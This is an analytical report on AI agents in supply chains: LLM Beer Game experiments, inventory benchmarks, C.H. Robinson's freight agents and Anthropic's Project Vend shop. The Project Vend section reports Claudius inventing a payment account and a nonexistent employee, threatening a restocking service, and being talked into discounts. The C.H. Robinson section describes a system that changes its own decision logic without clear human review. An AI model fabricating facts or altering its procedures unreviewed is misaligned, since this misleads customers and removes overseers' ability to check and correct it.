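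Small changes in wording also mattered. When Long and colleagues told the agents to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but their own table shows costs rising by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for Qwen. A firm that rewords a prompt should therefore test the whole system again, as it would after changing a formula.

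### How good were the students?

The student average of $3,207 is a poor guide to how a typical team did. Long and colleagues list costs for 12 teams but left one, which spent $208,920, out of the average. The other 11 spent between about $700 and nearly $8,800. The middle team spent $1,735, less than the cost with GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick without help. The best Llama set-up cost 67 per cent less than the student average but only 39 per cent less than the middle team. For the best Qwen set-up, the savings were 80 and 62 per cent. The best student team spent $695.50, only about $44 more than the best AI set-up.

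Much of the models' advantage thus came from avoiding the disastrous results of a few student teams. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a version of the game where weekly demand was random, between 0 and 8 cases, and every player knew this. They ran teams of DeepSeek and GPT models 32 times in each set-up and compared them with people in earlier experiments.

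The models reproduced the bullwhip effect, with the variance of orders growing by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain, but their orders varied much less than people's on average. Without shared information, the average variance was between 29 and 58 for the four types of model team, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 for two groups of human players. A typical model team was only somewhat steadier than a typical human team, with median variances of 12 to 23 for the models and 20 and 31 for the people. The difference in the averages came from a few people who placed very large orders.

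*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports a related result from nine experiments on business decisions, including the Beer Game. Language models usually showed the same biases as people but not the same spread of behaviour. A company that used models to simulate its human buyers could therefore miss the rare buyer who places a ruinous order.

### Would a formula have done better?

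Beating students shows little if a simple formula would beat them too. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) notes that the best policy for each firm under the game's usual conditions is a base-stock rule, the kind Alibaba built into DeepStock. It also notes that human players tend not to follow one. The published comparison of the models with the students does not include such a rule, but the cost of running the simulated supply chain with one is easy to estimate.

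In the simplest version, each firm orders exactly what its customer has just ordered, which keeps its stock plus incoming orders, minus backlog, at a fixed level. In an example where orders, deliveries and brewing each take two weeks, every firm starts with 12 cases in stock and receives 4 a week. When the public starts buying 8 a week, each firm runs down its stock while it waits for larger deliveries. The retailer ends up owing 12 cases, the wholesaler 8 and the distributor 4, but no firm ever orders more than 8 a week. The chain's total cost over 20 weeks is about $424, well below the $652 of the best AI set-up.

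This rule suits the standard game unusually well because demand changes only once and the starting stock almost covers the change. If the public had started buying 20 cases a week, the rule would have left a large permanent backlog. The models also had an advantage, because the prompt told them they were playing the Beer Distribution Game. Textbooks and papers have described the game for decades, so the models may have seen its usual demand pattern in training. According to Long and colleagues, the newer models often chose to order up to a target level, so part of their success came from applying the textbook rule.

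Some rules would not have done well. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024) points out that the reorder rule many shops use can make the bullwhip effect worse. For example, a shop that sells 4 cases a week but reorders every third week orders 0, 0 and then 12 cases from its supplier. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues tested a rule that adjusted its stock target to recent demand and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

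There is better evidence on formulas from tests with a single firm. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, built a benchmark of 1,320 ordering problems, some with real sales histories and some with invented ones. A method scores 1 if it serves every customer immediately and never has stock left over. These are the results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

| Who decides the order | Score |
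|---|---|
| A base-stock formula with a cap on each order | 0.445 |
| The model alone | 0.494 |
| The formula, using the model's forecasts | 0.501 |
| The model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.538 |

The model was better at noticing sudden changes in demand and lost orders. The formula was better when deliveries reliably took a long time, because the model struggled to keep track of what was on its way. With a four-week delay and invented histories, the formula scored 0.536, and three models working alone scored between 0.317 and 0.490. Delays in the Beer Game are about as long, which is a reason to doubt that a model alone would beat a good formula there.

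The formula in this benchmark was also fairly crude. In *SabreAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a better one at JD.com. It scored 0.631 without consulting a language model about any order. They used a model only in advance, to estimate each product's seasonal pattern from its description and to suggest a form for the ordering rule in some cases. Without the model's help, the formula still scored 0.618. Liu and colleagues had information about the benchmark while developing the formula, so it may do less well on new problems. But the result supports the approach Google took with Borg, where AI helped write a rule that then made the decisions.

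Baek and colleagues also tested whether people could improve the model's orders. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants each managed three products. The model scored 0.482 on its own and 0.534 when participants reviewed every order it proposed. When it placed the orders itself and participants could only give it general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. Participants helped most when they noticed something the model had missed, such as a lost order, and periodic guidance gave them fewer chances to correct these mistakes. Reviewing every order would be impractical at Alibaba's scale.

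A firm that chooses a language model also has to decide how to prompt and organise it. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of organising a model that ran the retailer in the Beer Game, while fixed formulas ran the other three firms. Having several copies of the model discuss each decision gave the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3, about 19,400, but the highest with GPT-4.1, about 54,700. A method that works with one model may therefore fail after a vendor replaces that model.

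### Different results from identical games

Unlike a formula, a language model may give different orders for the same inputs, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times through a 25-week game with identical demand and prompts:

| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
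| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

People are also inconsistent. Three of the seven student teams that played for 25 weeks spent more than $11,000, which is more than was spent in any of these runs. The models' inconsistency matters most when the alternative is a formula rather than a person.

The differences between runs were also larger for some firms than for others. In week 15, for example, the Qwen retailer placed almost the same order in every run, while the factory's orders varied widely. The spread for each firm tended to grow as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this agent bullwhip. It refers to how much a firm's order for the same week differs between identical games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect refers to how much a firm's orders swing from week to week within one game.

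In a real chain, orders vary both because demand changes and because the agents decide inconsistently. Long and colleagues separate the two causes:

variance of orders = variance due to demand + variance due to the agents' decisions.

They use the term "decision bullwhip" for the growth of the second part along the chain. To isolate it, they kept public demand at 4 cases a week in every run. A chain following a fixed rule could have ordered 4 cases every week, but the agents' orders varied, with greater variation further up the chain and later in the game.

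A simplified mathematical model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each firm aims for θ weeks of expected demand and moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the latest order, as in the earlier example. Each firm also makes a random error in its target, with variance σ². Then the variance due to decisions at the kth firm from the public is at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ).

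The 2 is there because a firm that orders one case too many this week has to order one too few next week to get back to its target, so each error affects two orders. The next firm's forecasting multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by Γ, which is about 4.1 with θ = 4 and λ = ¼, as before. If the random error has a standard deviation of one case, the standard deviation of orders is at least 1.4 cases for the retailer, 3.2 for the wholesaler, 6.7 for the distributor and 13.7 for the factory.

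Suppliers therefore bear much of the cost of inconsistency that begins with their customers. A retailer that tested only its own agent might find orders off by a case or two and decide the agent was reliable enough.

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but the results still varied widely between runs. They attribute this to errors that remain after the vote and grow along the chain. That cannot fully explain the result, because in their mathematical model, cutting the variance of each firm's errors by nine-tenths would cut the resulting variance at the factory by the same proportion.

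Their other explanation, that the models had no stable ordering policy to begin with, is more convincing. Some overreacted to backlogs or ignored beer that was already on its way, and voting can't correct a mistake like that if all hundred answers contain it. Voting also does little when a model answers 8 cases about half the time and 40 the other half, because the winner is close to random even with 100 votes.

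### A budget or more training

The budget capped each agent's total spending at twice total public demand, so that an agent with a sudden backlog could not place an enormous order. For Qwen in the 25-week game, the budget reduced the average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of the worst run by 45 per cent. The standard deviation fell from 26 to 12 per cent of the average. In the 20-week game, a budget reduced costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

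A real firm would find such a limit harder to set because it would not know total demand in advance. Suppose it expects to sell 200 cases and lets its agent buy up to 400. If customers want 500, the limit guarantees a shortage, even if the agent forecasts demand correctly. If they want only 100, the agent can still buy four times as many as the firm can sell. Like a maximum number of replicas, the limit needs revising as demand changes.

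The alternative was to train the model for the task by reinforcement learning. Long and colleagues had Qwen play groups of simulated games with many levels of demand. After each group, they compared the costs that followed each decision with the group's average, and adjusted the model to make decisions that led to lower costs more likely. All four firms used the same model during training, so it learned from every point in the chain. After training, each firm ran its own copy and saw only its own information.

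Training reduced Qwen's average cost in the 25-week game from $1,585 to $952 and the cost of its worst run from $2,847 to $1,353. The standard deviation fell to 13 per cent of the average. No firm ordered 100 cases or more in any week, even without a budget. Adding a budget to the trained model improved results only slightly further.

But when Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs, the chain did worse than it did without training. This limits who can use the method. A company that owns its shops, warehouses and factory could pool their costs and train one model. Four independent firms would have to share cost data they normally keep from their customers and suppliers. If they won't, each can still set a budget for its own agent.

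The training results also do not settle whether language models can outperform formulas. Under the assumptions used earlier, the rule of ordering whatever the customer ordered would cost about $554 over 25 weeks, which is still less than the trained model's cost.

### When one unit stops following a rule

Replacing a rule with AI decisions can cause problems even when the decisions are perfectly consistent. Agrawal and colleagues show this by adding a second unit to their model of the choice between rules and decisions. The two units do best when their actions match. For example, a shop may order a normal or a large load each week, and before the order arrives, its warehouse has to book enough staff to pack it.

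If the shop follows a rule of always ordering a normal load, the warehouse always books the right number of staff. If the shop instead orders according to predictions, its orders vary. Suppose demand is normal with probability p = 0.8 and high otherwise, and the predictions are right with probability e = 0.9. The shop then orders a large load in 26 per cent of weeks: 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent when it correctly predicts high demand, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent when it wrongly does. A normal load is still the most likely order, so the warehouse does best to keep planning for it, but it now books the wrong number of staff in the 26 per cent of weeks when the shop orders a large load.

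In general, the share is

e − p(2e − 1) = 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26.

Agrawal and colleagues call this the AI bullwhip effect. The name is a little misleading, because swings in orders do not grow along a chain as they do in the Beer Game. The problem arises because the warehouse can no longer anticipate what the shop will order. Better predictions reduce the problem but cannot remove it, because even with perfect predictions the shop would order a large load in the 20 per cent of weeks when demand was high, and the warehouse would not be ready.

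These mismatches can outweigh the benefit of the predictions. With the payoffs from the opening example (100 for a suitable choice and 60 for an unsuitable one), predictions gain the shop 4 a week before the cost of deciding. If each mismatch costs the warehouse 20, the warehouse loses an average of 0.26 × 20 = 5.2 a week, so the two units together are worse off. A manager who looked only at the shop's results would count the project as a success.

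One remedy is for the shop to tell the warehouse what it will order before the warehouse books its staff, so that staffing always matches the order. At a cost of 1 a week, this would leave 3 of the original gain of 4. The shop may have to commit to its order earlier, though, when its prediction is less accurate.

The model assumes that the receiving unit always understands the message and acts on it correctly, but the Beer Game experiments suggest that this depends on the message's content. Telling every agent what the public had bought that week reduced costs by 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 25 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 7 per cent for Qwen. The older GPT-4o mini did much better when agents also received five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, but more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. Long and colleagues found that information about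 stock and incoming deliveries helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing stock and backlog figures made orders steadier for all four types of model team. With one DeepSeek model, the median variance fell from 19 to 11. Their players already knew the range of public demand, so the extra figures may have been easier to interpret than in the standard game, where demand suddenly doubles. Until somebody tests this directly, a firm has to experiment to find out which information helps its own agents.

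The other remedy is to give slack to the unit that has to adapt. The warehouse could keep extra staff on call, so that an unexpected large load costs it 5 instead of 20. The average loss from mismatches would fall from 5.2 to 1.3 a week, and the predictions would be worth using if the extra staff cost less than 2.7 a week. Accurate predictions reduced the need for slack in the single-task model, but here they create a need for it in a different place. In another example from Agrawal and colleagues, a pricing department adopts AI predictions that the production department cannot see. The production department then does best to make more goods than before, so the firm holds more stock.

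They also assume that both units want the highest combined payoff, as two departments of one company might. If the shop and the warehouse belong to different firms, the shop keeps the gain of 4 and the warehouse pays for the extra staff. The warehouse's owner would then have reason to ask for a higher price, advance notice of orders, or a limit on how much orders can change from week to week.

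## Freight brokerage at C.H. Robinson

Many shippers, the companies with goods to move, use freight brokers to arrange transport with carriers, the companies that own the trucks. Nearly 28,000 brokers arrange about a third of all freight in the United States, according to Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026).

C.H. Robinson is one of the largest freight brokers. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, puts its 2025 volume at about 37 million shipments for 75,000 customers. The company owns very little transport equipment. It usually charges the shipper one price, pays the carrier a lower one and keeps the difference. If the shipper pays $2,000 and the carrier receives $1,700, the broker has $300 to cover its staff and other costs. AI agents now do much of the work its staff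 used to do.

### One load from quote to payment

Suppose a soap maker in Ohio has to send a truckload to a supermarket warehouse in Texas. It asks the broker for a quote and, if the price is acceptable, tenders the load, which means formally offering it. The broker finds a carrier, books times for loading and unloading, deals with any trouble on the way and pays the carrier after delivery. Before AI agents, fixed rules could do part of each step:

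| Step | What a fixed rule could do | What needed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Look up the route in a rate table | Price an unusual load or a route with no agreed rate |
| Tender | Accept an order in a standard electronic form | Read an emailed order and type it in |
| Carrier choice | Offer the load to each carrier in a routing guide in turn | Find another carrier when they all refuse |
| Appointment | Request a standard time slot | Agree a time that suits both the warehouse and the driver |
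| Exception, such as a breakdown | Send an alert that the truck is late | Decide what to do and tell everyone affected |
| Payment | Pay an invoice that matches the agreed price | Settle a disputed charge |

A routing guide lists carriers in order of preference, usually with a price agreed in advance for each. It works as long as those prices are close to the market. If every carrier in the guide has agreed to $1,700 but can earn $2,000 elsewhere, they may all refuse the load, and the guide doesn't cover what to do next. In early 2026, hiring a truck at short notice cost about 19 per cent more than a year before, and carriers turned down more loads at the old prices. As a result, "contractual route guides began to fail", according to a company executive quoted in MarketBeat's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

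Simple automation fails more often because of emails than because of market swings. A customer might write, "Same as last week plus two pallets, and it has to be there before the promotion." A program that expects a weight and a date in fixed places will find neither. A person or a language model can look up last week's order and ask when the promotion starts, although the model may not handle identical emails the same way every time.

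Ocean freight quotes also depend on facts that keep changing. C.H. Robinson gives the example of a quote for goods leaving Shanghai. The city has two ports, one of which is a longer drive away on a toll road, and 43 terminals that charge different fees. A rate table could hold every fee, but someone would have to keep it up to date. Staff in two time zones used to call terminals for each quote. Now one AI agent works out which port the customer means, and another checks the terminals' websites daily and looks for fee notices in emails.

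### What the agents decide

C.H. Robinson reported more than 30 AI agents in its February 2026 Form 10-K and hundreds in a presentation that May (C.H. Robinson, 2026). The count depends on how the company divides the work, since a single ocean shipment task can involve more than a dozen agents.

Some agents mainly transfer information. The orders agent reads a customer's request and enters it in the company's system. C.H. Robinson's *What Is Lean AI?* reports that it handles 5,500 truckload orders a day, and chief executive Dave Bozeman says in McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption* that it saves 600 hours a day. That equals 75 eight-hour workdays, or about six and a half minutes an order if both figures cover the same period. Other agents answer tracking requests, collect proof of delivery and classify freight that will share a truck with other customers' goods.

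Other agents make choices that cost money if they are wrong. Appointment software picks pickup and delivery times at 43,000 locations, though customer account staff maintain the model for each location. In ocean freight, one agent can suggest whether to ship goods from a German factory through Hamburg, Bremerhaven or Rotterdam, and another chooses where to combine small shipments. For customs, the company describes AI only as helping with the documents.

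The quoting agent sets prices. Bozeman says in Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026) that employees could answer only about 60 per cent of requests and might take 20 minutes, while the agent answers every request in 31 seconds.

A fast quote helps when a shipper is comparing several brokers, but the price can still be wrong. Suppose the right price for the Texas load is $2,000, and the agent's quotes are $200 too high half the time and $200 too low the other half. The quotes are right on average, but shippers who can get $2,000 elsewhere will reject the high ones and accept the low ones, so the broker earns $100 a load instead of $300. The broker may also have to honour the low price, since software can make a binding contract. To judge a quoting agent, a broker therefore needs to know the agent's errors on the loads the broker won, which may be much worse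 than its errors on all quotes.

### What "handling" 92 per cent of shipments covers

In fourth-party logistics (4PL), C.H. Robinson runs a customer's whole shipping operation and manages the transport companies involved. C.H. Robinson (2026) announced that its technology was "autonomously handling 92% of 4PL shipments", from order creation through tendering, routing, delivery, exceptions and payment. The software, called the Lean AI Planner, coordinates hundreds of agents.

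The company has not defined "handling" precisely enough to show how much work people still do. On a strict reading, no employee worked on any step of those shipments. If the six steps in the table succeed independently, the agents would have to complete each one unaided about 98.6 per cent of the time, because 0.986⁶ is about 0.92. On a looser reading, a shipment counts if the Planner runs its workflow, even if an employee had to find a replacement truck. Jordan Kass, who runs the division, told FreightWaves that the Planner drives 92 per cent of the shipments autonomously (*C.H. Robinson's next AI step*), which fits either reading.

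Even on the strict reading, 92 per cent of shipments may account for much less than 92 per cent of the work. If a routine shipment took an employee ten minutes and a difficult one took two hours, the 92 routine shipments in every 100 would take 920 minutes and the other eight would take 960. Automating all the routine shipments would save slightly less than half the labour.

The claim also covers a small part of the company. Managed Solutions, the division that serves 4PL customers, earned just under 4 per cent of the company's adjusted gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 ($31.2 million of $808.4 million), according to Zacks Equity Research's *C.H. Robinson (CHRW) Up 13.7% Since Last Earnings Report* (2026). Adjusted gross profit is revenue minus what the company pays for transport and goods it resells. Kass expects the same tools to spread to the main brokerage business.

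The incentives are different in Managed Solutions, where the carrier's contract is typically with the customer and C.H. Robinson collects a fee. If the Planner picks an unnecessarily expensive truck, the customer pays the extra cost, whereas in ordinary brokerage it comes out of the broker's own $300. A 4PL customer therefore has more reason to check the system's choices.

### A system that changes its own procedure

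In 2026, the company added the Lean AI Engineer, which studies how shipments turned out and looks for improvements. It can assess a customer's whole supply chain in 25 to 30 minutes, a job that can otherwise take four weeks. Kass says that it "adapts logic and influences future decisions". The Engineer can change how the Planner decides what to do with later loads.

Some of its output is ordinary advice. Kass gives the example of a customer that sends three part-loads a week to the same place and could send one full truck instead. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* reports that one customer saved more than $1 million a year by moving to a weekly schedule. Another served three delivery locations from one pickup, which cut its loads by 81 per cent and its costs by around 40 per cent. Replacing three trucks with one would cut loads by only 67 per cent, so the second customer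 probably also shipped less often or filled its trucks better.

Shipping less often means holding more stock, a cost that may not appear on the freight bill. A warehouse that uses 21 pallets a week and receives seven at a time holds about three and a half on average, not counting safety stock. If all 21 arrive together, it holds about ten and a half. Whether the cheaper transport justifies the extra stock is a matter of judgement, and the company that saves on freight may not own the warehouse. C.H. Robinson says the Engineer has enough information about each customer to avoid proposing weekly deliveries to a car factory that needs parts every day.

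C.H. Robinson is less clear about who approves the changes. On its *Lean AI Engineer* product page, the company denies that the system replaces human decisions and describes its output as "insights and recommendations". In the launch announcement, however, Kass says the system will repair itself "without an alert or a human noticing a problem first". Both statements can be true if customers approve a new delivery schedule while smaller changes, such as how the Planner ranks carriers, take effect automatically. The company has not said which changes need customer approval or who, if anyone, reviews the automatic ones.

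Such changes need review because, like a new objective in Alibaba's ordering system, they affect many decisions at once. They also affect the evidence available for judging them. If the Engineer lowers a carrier's ranking after three late deliveries in a snowstorm, the Planner gives that carrier fewer loads, which leaves fewer results that could show the ranking was unfair.

A harmful change can be hard to detect. Suppose 4 per cent of a customer's loads arrive late and a change to the logic raises this to 5 per cent. The company would need about 6,700 loads under each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A customer that ships 200 loads a week, half under each version, would take 67 weeks to supply both sets. If the Engineer made another change every week, nobody could tell which change had caused the delays.

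Google could test its new scheduling rule for Borg on records of past jobs before using it. A broker can only partly test a change this way, because its records don't show whether a carrier it rejected would have arrived on time. It can still have someone approve changes above a certain size, try each change on a random share of loads and keep the old version ready. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) recommends that people validate what such systems learn, and that firms keep auditable records of decisions and track each version. Metzger works for SAP, which sells supply-chain software and has an interest in wider adoption. The paper also warns that companies with similar data and logic could all seek the same transport at once. If several brokers' systems learned to favour the same carriers, the brokers would bid against one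 another for the same trucks.

### What the accounts show

Auditors check the financial statements in the Form 10-K. The same document contains headcount, shipment numbers and descriptions of the AI agents, but these are the company's own figures and lie outside the audited statements. Quarterly results are not audited either. The 2025 changes below come from FreshPlaza's *C.H. Robinson posts US$16.2 billion revenue in 2025*, and the 2026 results from Zacks Equity Research and MarketBeat:

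| Measure | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $16.2 billion, down 8.4% | Audited |
| Income from operations, 2025 | $795 million, up 18.8% | Audited |
| Employees, end of 2025 | 11,855 | Company count |
| Average headcount, third quarter 2026 | Down 10.4% in a year | Company count |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter 2026 | 36%, up 3.3 points in a year | Unaudited |
| Shipments per person, early 2026 | Up more than 50% since the end of 2022 | Company measure |

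The operating margin here is a share of adjusted gross profit, so it looks much higher than it would as a share of revenue.

In 2025, income from operations rose even though adjusted gross profit fell by 1.7 per cent, so the improvement came from lower operating costs. Automation is meant to lower such costs, but C.H. Robinson also completed the sale of its European trucking business that February, and the staff who left with it count towards the fall in headcount. In its third-quarter results, the company attributed lower personnel expenses primarily to that sale, cost cutting and productivity improvements. The shareholder letter in its *2025 Annual Report* credits the year's 25 per cent growth in earnings per share to "operating discipline", with AI as one part of a wider reorganisation.

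In the third quarter of 2026, North American volume rose by 3.5 per cent with a smaller workforce, which suggests a gain in productivity. Adjusted gross profit per truckload rose by 17 per cent. Better pricing by AI may explain some of that increase, but it could also have come from the market, where trucking prices had risen by more than 30 per cent in a year. Personnel expenses rose by 3.1 per cent despite the smaller workforce, mainly because of higher incentive pay.

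None of these figures compares similar freight with and without AI. C.H. Robinson could make that comparison by sending a random share of quote requests to employees instead of the AI and measuring the profit on the loads each group won, as Amazon did when it randomly assigned products to its learned ordering system. Thomas O'Connor, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Computer Weekly that companies across the field want productivity gains but lack clarity about outcomes.

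### Mistakes and unsafe carriers

Independent evidence about the agents' mistakes is scarce. No outside source seems to have counted wrong quotes, fraudulent carriers accepted, or complaints from customers and carriers in a way that separates the agents' work from employees' work. Zacks Equity Research reports higher claims expenses in the third quarter of 2026, but nothing connects them to AI.

The best-documented dispute about the company's choice of carrier predates the agents. In December 2017, a truck hauling a load that C.H. Robinson had arranged hit Shawn Montgomery's stopped vehicle in Illinois, and Montgomery lost a leg. The carrier, Caribe Transport II, had a "conditional" federal safety rating, and Montgomery argued that the broker should not have hired it. In May 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal law does not block such a claim, as Truckinginfo's *Supreme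 Court Ruling Puts Freight Broker Vetting Practices in Spotlight* reports. The court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been negligent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that brokers who act reasonably and use reputable carriers should be able to defend themselves.

Brokers have no common standard for vetting carriers. About 97 per cent of active US carriers have no federal safety rating, according to Rob Carpenter, a former broker who now works as an expert witness, in FreightWaves' *The freight brokerage model broke carrier selection* (2026). A rule that excludes carriers with bad ratings so excludes very few. Carpenter would look instead at crash records, how often inspectors take a carrier's trucks off the road, repeated changes of insurer, and addresses that dozens of carriers share. Some of these signs may reveal a carrier that has reopened under a new name after losing its licence.

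AI could improve on the old practice because an agent can check all these records for every load, which an employee in a hurry cannot do. C.H. Robinson says it confirms that its US carriers have licences and insurance, and chooses among them by service score, available equipment, price and other factors. Whether an agent chooses better depends on how much weight it gives to safety compared with price.

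A system that learns from results could easily get this weight wrong. Suppose less safe carriers cost $50 less per load, and a serious accident costs the company $10 million, the deductible on its motor insurance. One extra serious accident per 200,000 loads would cancel out the saving. It would take 600,000 loads without such an accident to show that the rate is lower, by the rule of thumb used for cooling systems. The system would have hundreds of thousands of records of the $50 saving before it had useful evidence about accidents. People therefore have to set, in advance, minimum safety standards that the Engineer cannot change.

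The loss can be much larger than the deductible. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) reports a $604 million judgment in a case involving the company, more than four times its $135 million motor insurance limit. According to the article, brokers that respond by supervising carriers more closely can instead become liable for controlling how those carriers operate.

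### Why Mercury keeps AI narrow

Mercury ships medical devices, diagnostic kits and biological samples, many of which must stay at a controlled temperature. Its chief executive, Josh Medow, told TechTarget that the company had limited what its AI may do. An internal chatbot answers questions from the coordinators who manage shipments. The first version failed because it drew on old files that contradicted newer ones, so Mercury disconnected it from the company's wider data and rebuilt it from current documents that staff had verified.

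Medow does not plan to let AI act alone on disruptions that involve many parties. If a flight delay holds up a shipment from Boston to London, somebody may have to find another carrier, weigh the options for the customer, update the customs broker and warn the recipient. These tasks depend on one another. For example, the customs broker needs to know which flight was chosen to prepare for the right arrival.

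The cost of failure makes this caution reasonable. Brad Forester, a logistics consultant, notes in the same article that missed shipments can bring contractual penalties. Suppose a coordinator spends $50 worth of time on each disruption, and a late medical shipment costs $5,000 in penalties and spoiled goods. Using AI instead loses money if it causes more than one extra late delivery per 100 disruptions. If the shipment is a pallet of soap and a late delivery costs $200, the limit is one in four. C.H. Robinson and Mercury could therefore reasonably give equally good AI different amounts of authority.

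The calculation would change if AI made fewer mistakes than the coordinators, but Medow gives no error rates for either. Mercury could find out by looking at what the AI system would have done while people still made the decisions, as Google's teams did with Autopilot. The coordinators would need to write down their own plans before seeing the system's, or the comparison would partly measure how often they deferred to it.

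## A shop run by a language model

Mercury keeps AI away from complicated disruptions because one late medical shipment can cost thousands of dollars. A bad decision in an office snack shop usually costs a few dollars, so a firm can let AI run almost everything and see what goes wrong. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried this at its San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. It worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses.

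### The shop and its manager

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month, according to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 report on the first phase. It was instructed to make a profit by selling popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published instructions omit the starting balance.

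Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on Slack. Claudius could search the web, send emails and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

Andon Labs staff did the physical work, restocking and inspecting the shop for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius, whose emails could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

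### What two fixed rules would have done

A small shop could run much of this on two rules. One sets each price at cost plus a fixed markup, such as 50 per cent, so a drink that costs the shop $2 sells for $3. The other sets when to reorder and how much. Claudius had room for about 30 of each product, so the shop might order 20 more whenever stock fell to ten.

Claudius restocked about as well as a reorder rule would have, buying more when products ran low, but it set prices worse than a markup rule would have. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became an office craze, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. It bought a large batch and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. A markup rule cannot make that mistake because it calculates the price from the cost.

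The rule can still lose money if the shop adds discounts. With a markup of m and a discount of d, the shop recovers its cost only if

(1 + m)(1 − d) ≥ 1.

Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although one of them pointed out that they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. At that discount, the shop loses money on any item it sells to an employee with a markup of less than a third. For example, an item that costs $3 and is marked up 20 per cent is listed at $3.60, and an employee pays $2.70.

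A fixed markup also doesn't account for what customers are willing to pay. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Accepting would have earned $85, compared with $7.50 under the 50 per cent rule. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind, and earned nothing. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out, as a shop following the rule would have done.

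Claudius quickly found suppliers for the Dutch chocolate milk that a customer wanted, which neither rule could have done. It was most useful for choosing products and finding suppliers, and least reliable at arithmetic that a rule does easily.

### Discounts and invented facts

Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, reductions on prices it had already quoted, and free goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

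The model also made things up. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If outside customers had relied on promises like these, the shop might have been legally liable for them.

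The shop lost money. Anthropic thought better instructions and tools could fix most of the errors. It also suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic rewrote Claudius's instructions and gave it a customer database, a web browser and a constant display of what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also create payment links, which let it collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase.

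The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic reports these effects for the main changes:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Required research before quoting a price or delivery date | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| A supervising agent | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
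| A separate agent for custom merchandise | A decent profit on many of its products |

In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Anthropic counts this requirement among its most effective changes and compares it to bureaucracy, because a checklist preserves what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

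The supervising agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, helped less. It set sales targets and announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could fall below a 50 per cent margin. It then approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds and store credits may also have used up much of what the shop saved by giving fewer discounts. One full refund on a $10 item cancels the saving from avoiding a 20 per cent discount on five such items. Anthropic says the business may have become profitable despite the supervising agent.

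Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and so had the same blind spots. The merchandise agent also shared much of the technology, but it had a separate job and did not have to catch Claudius's mistakes. Some of its profit came from new equipment, since metal cubes became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them.

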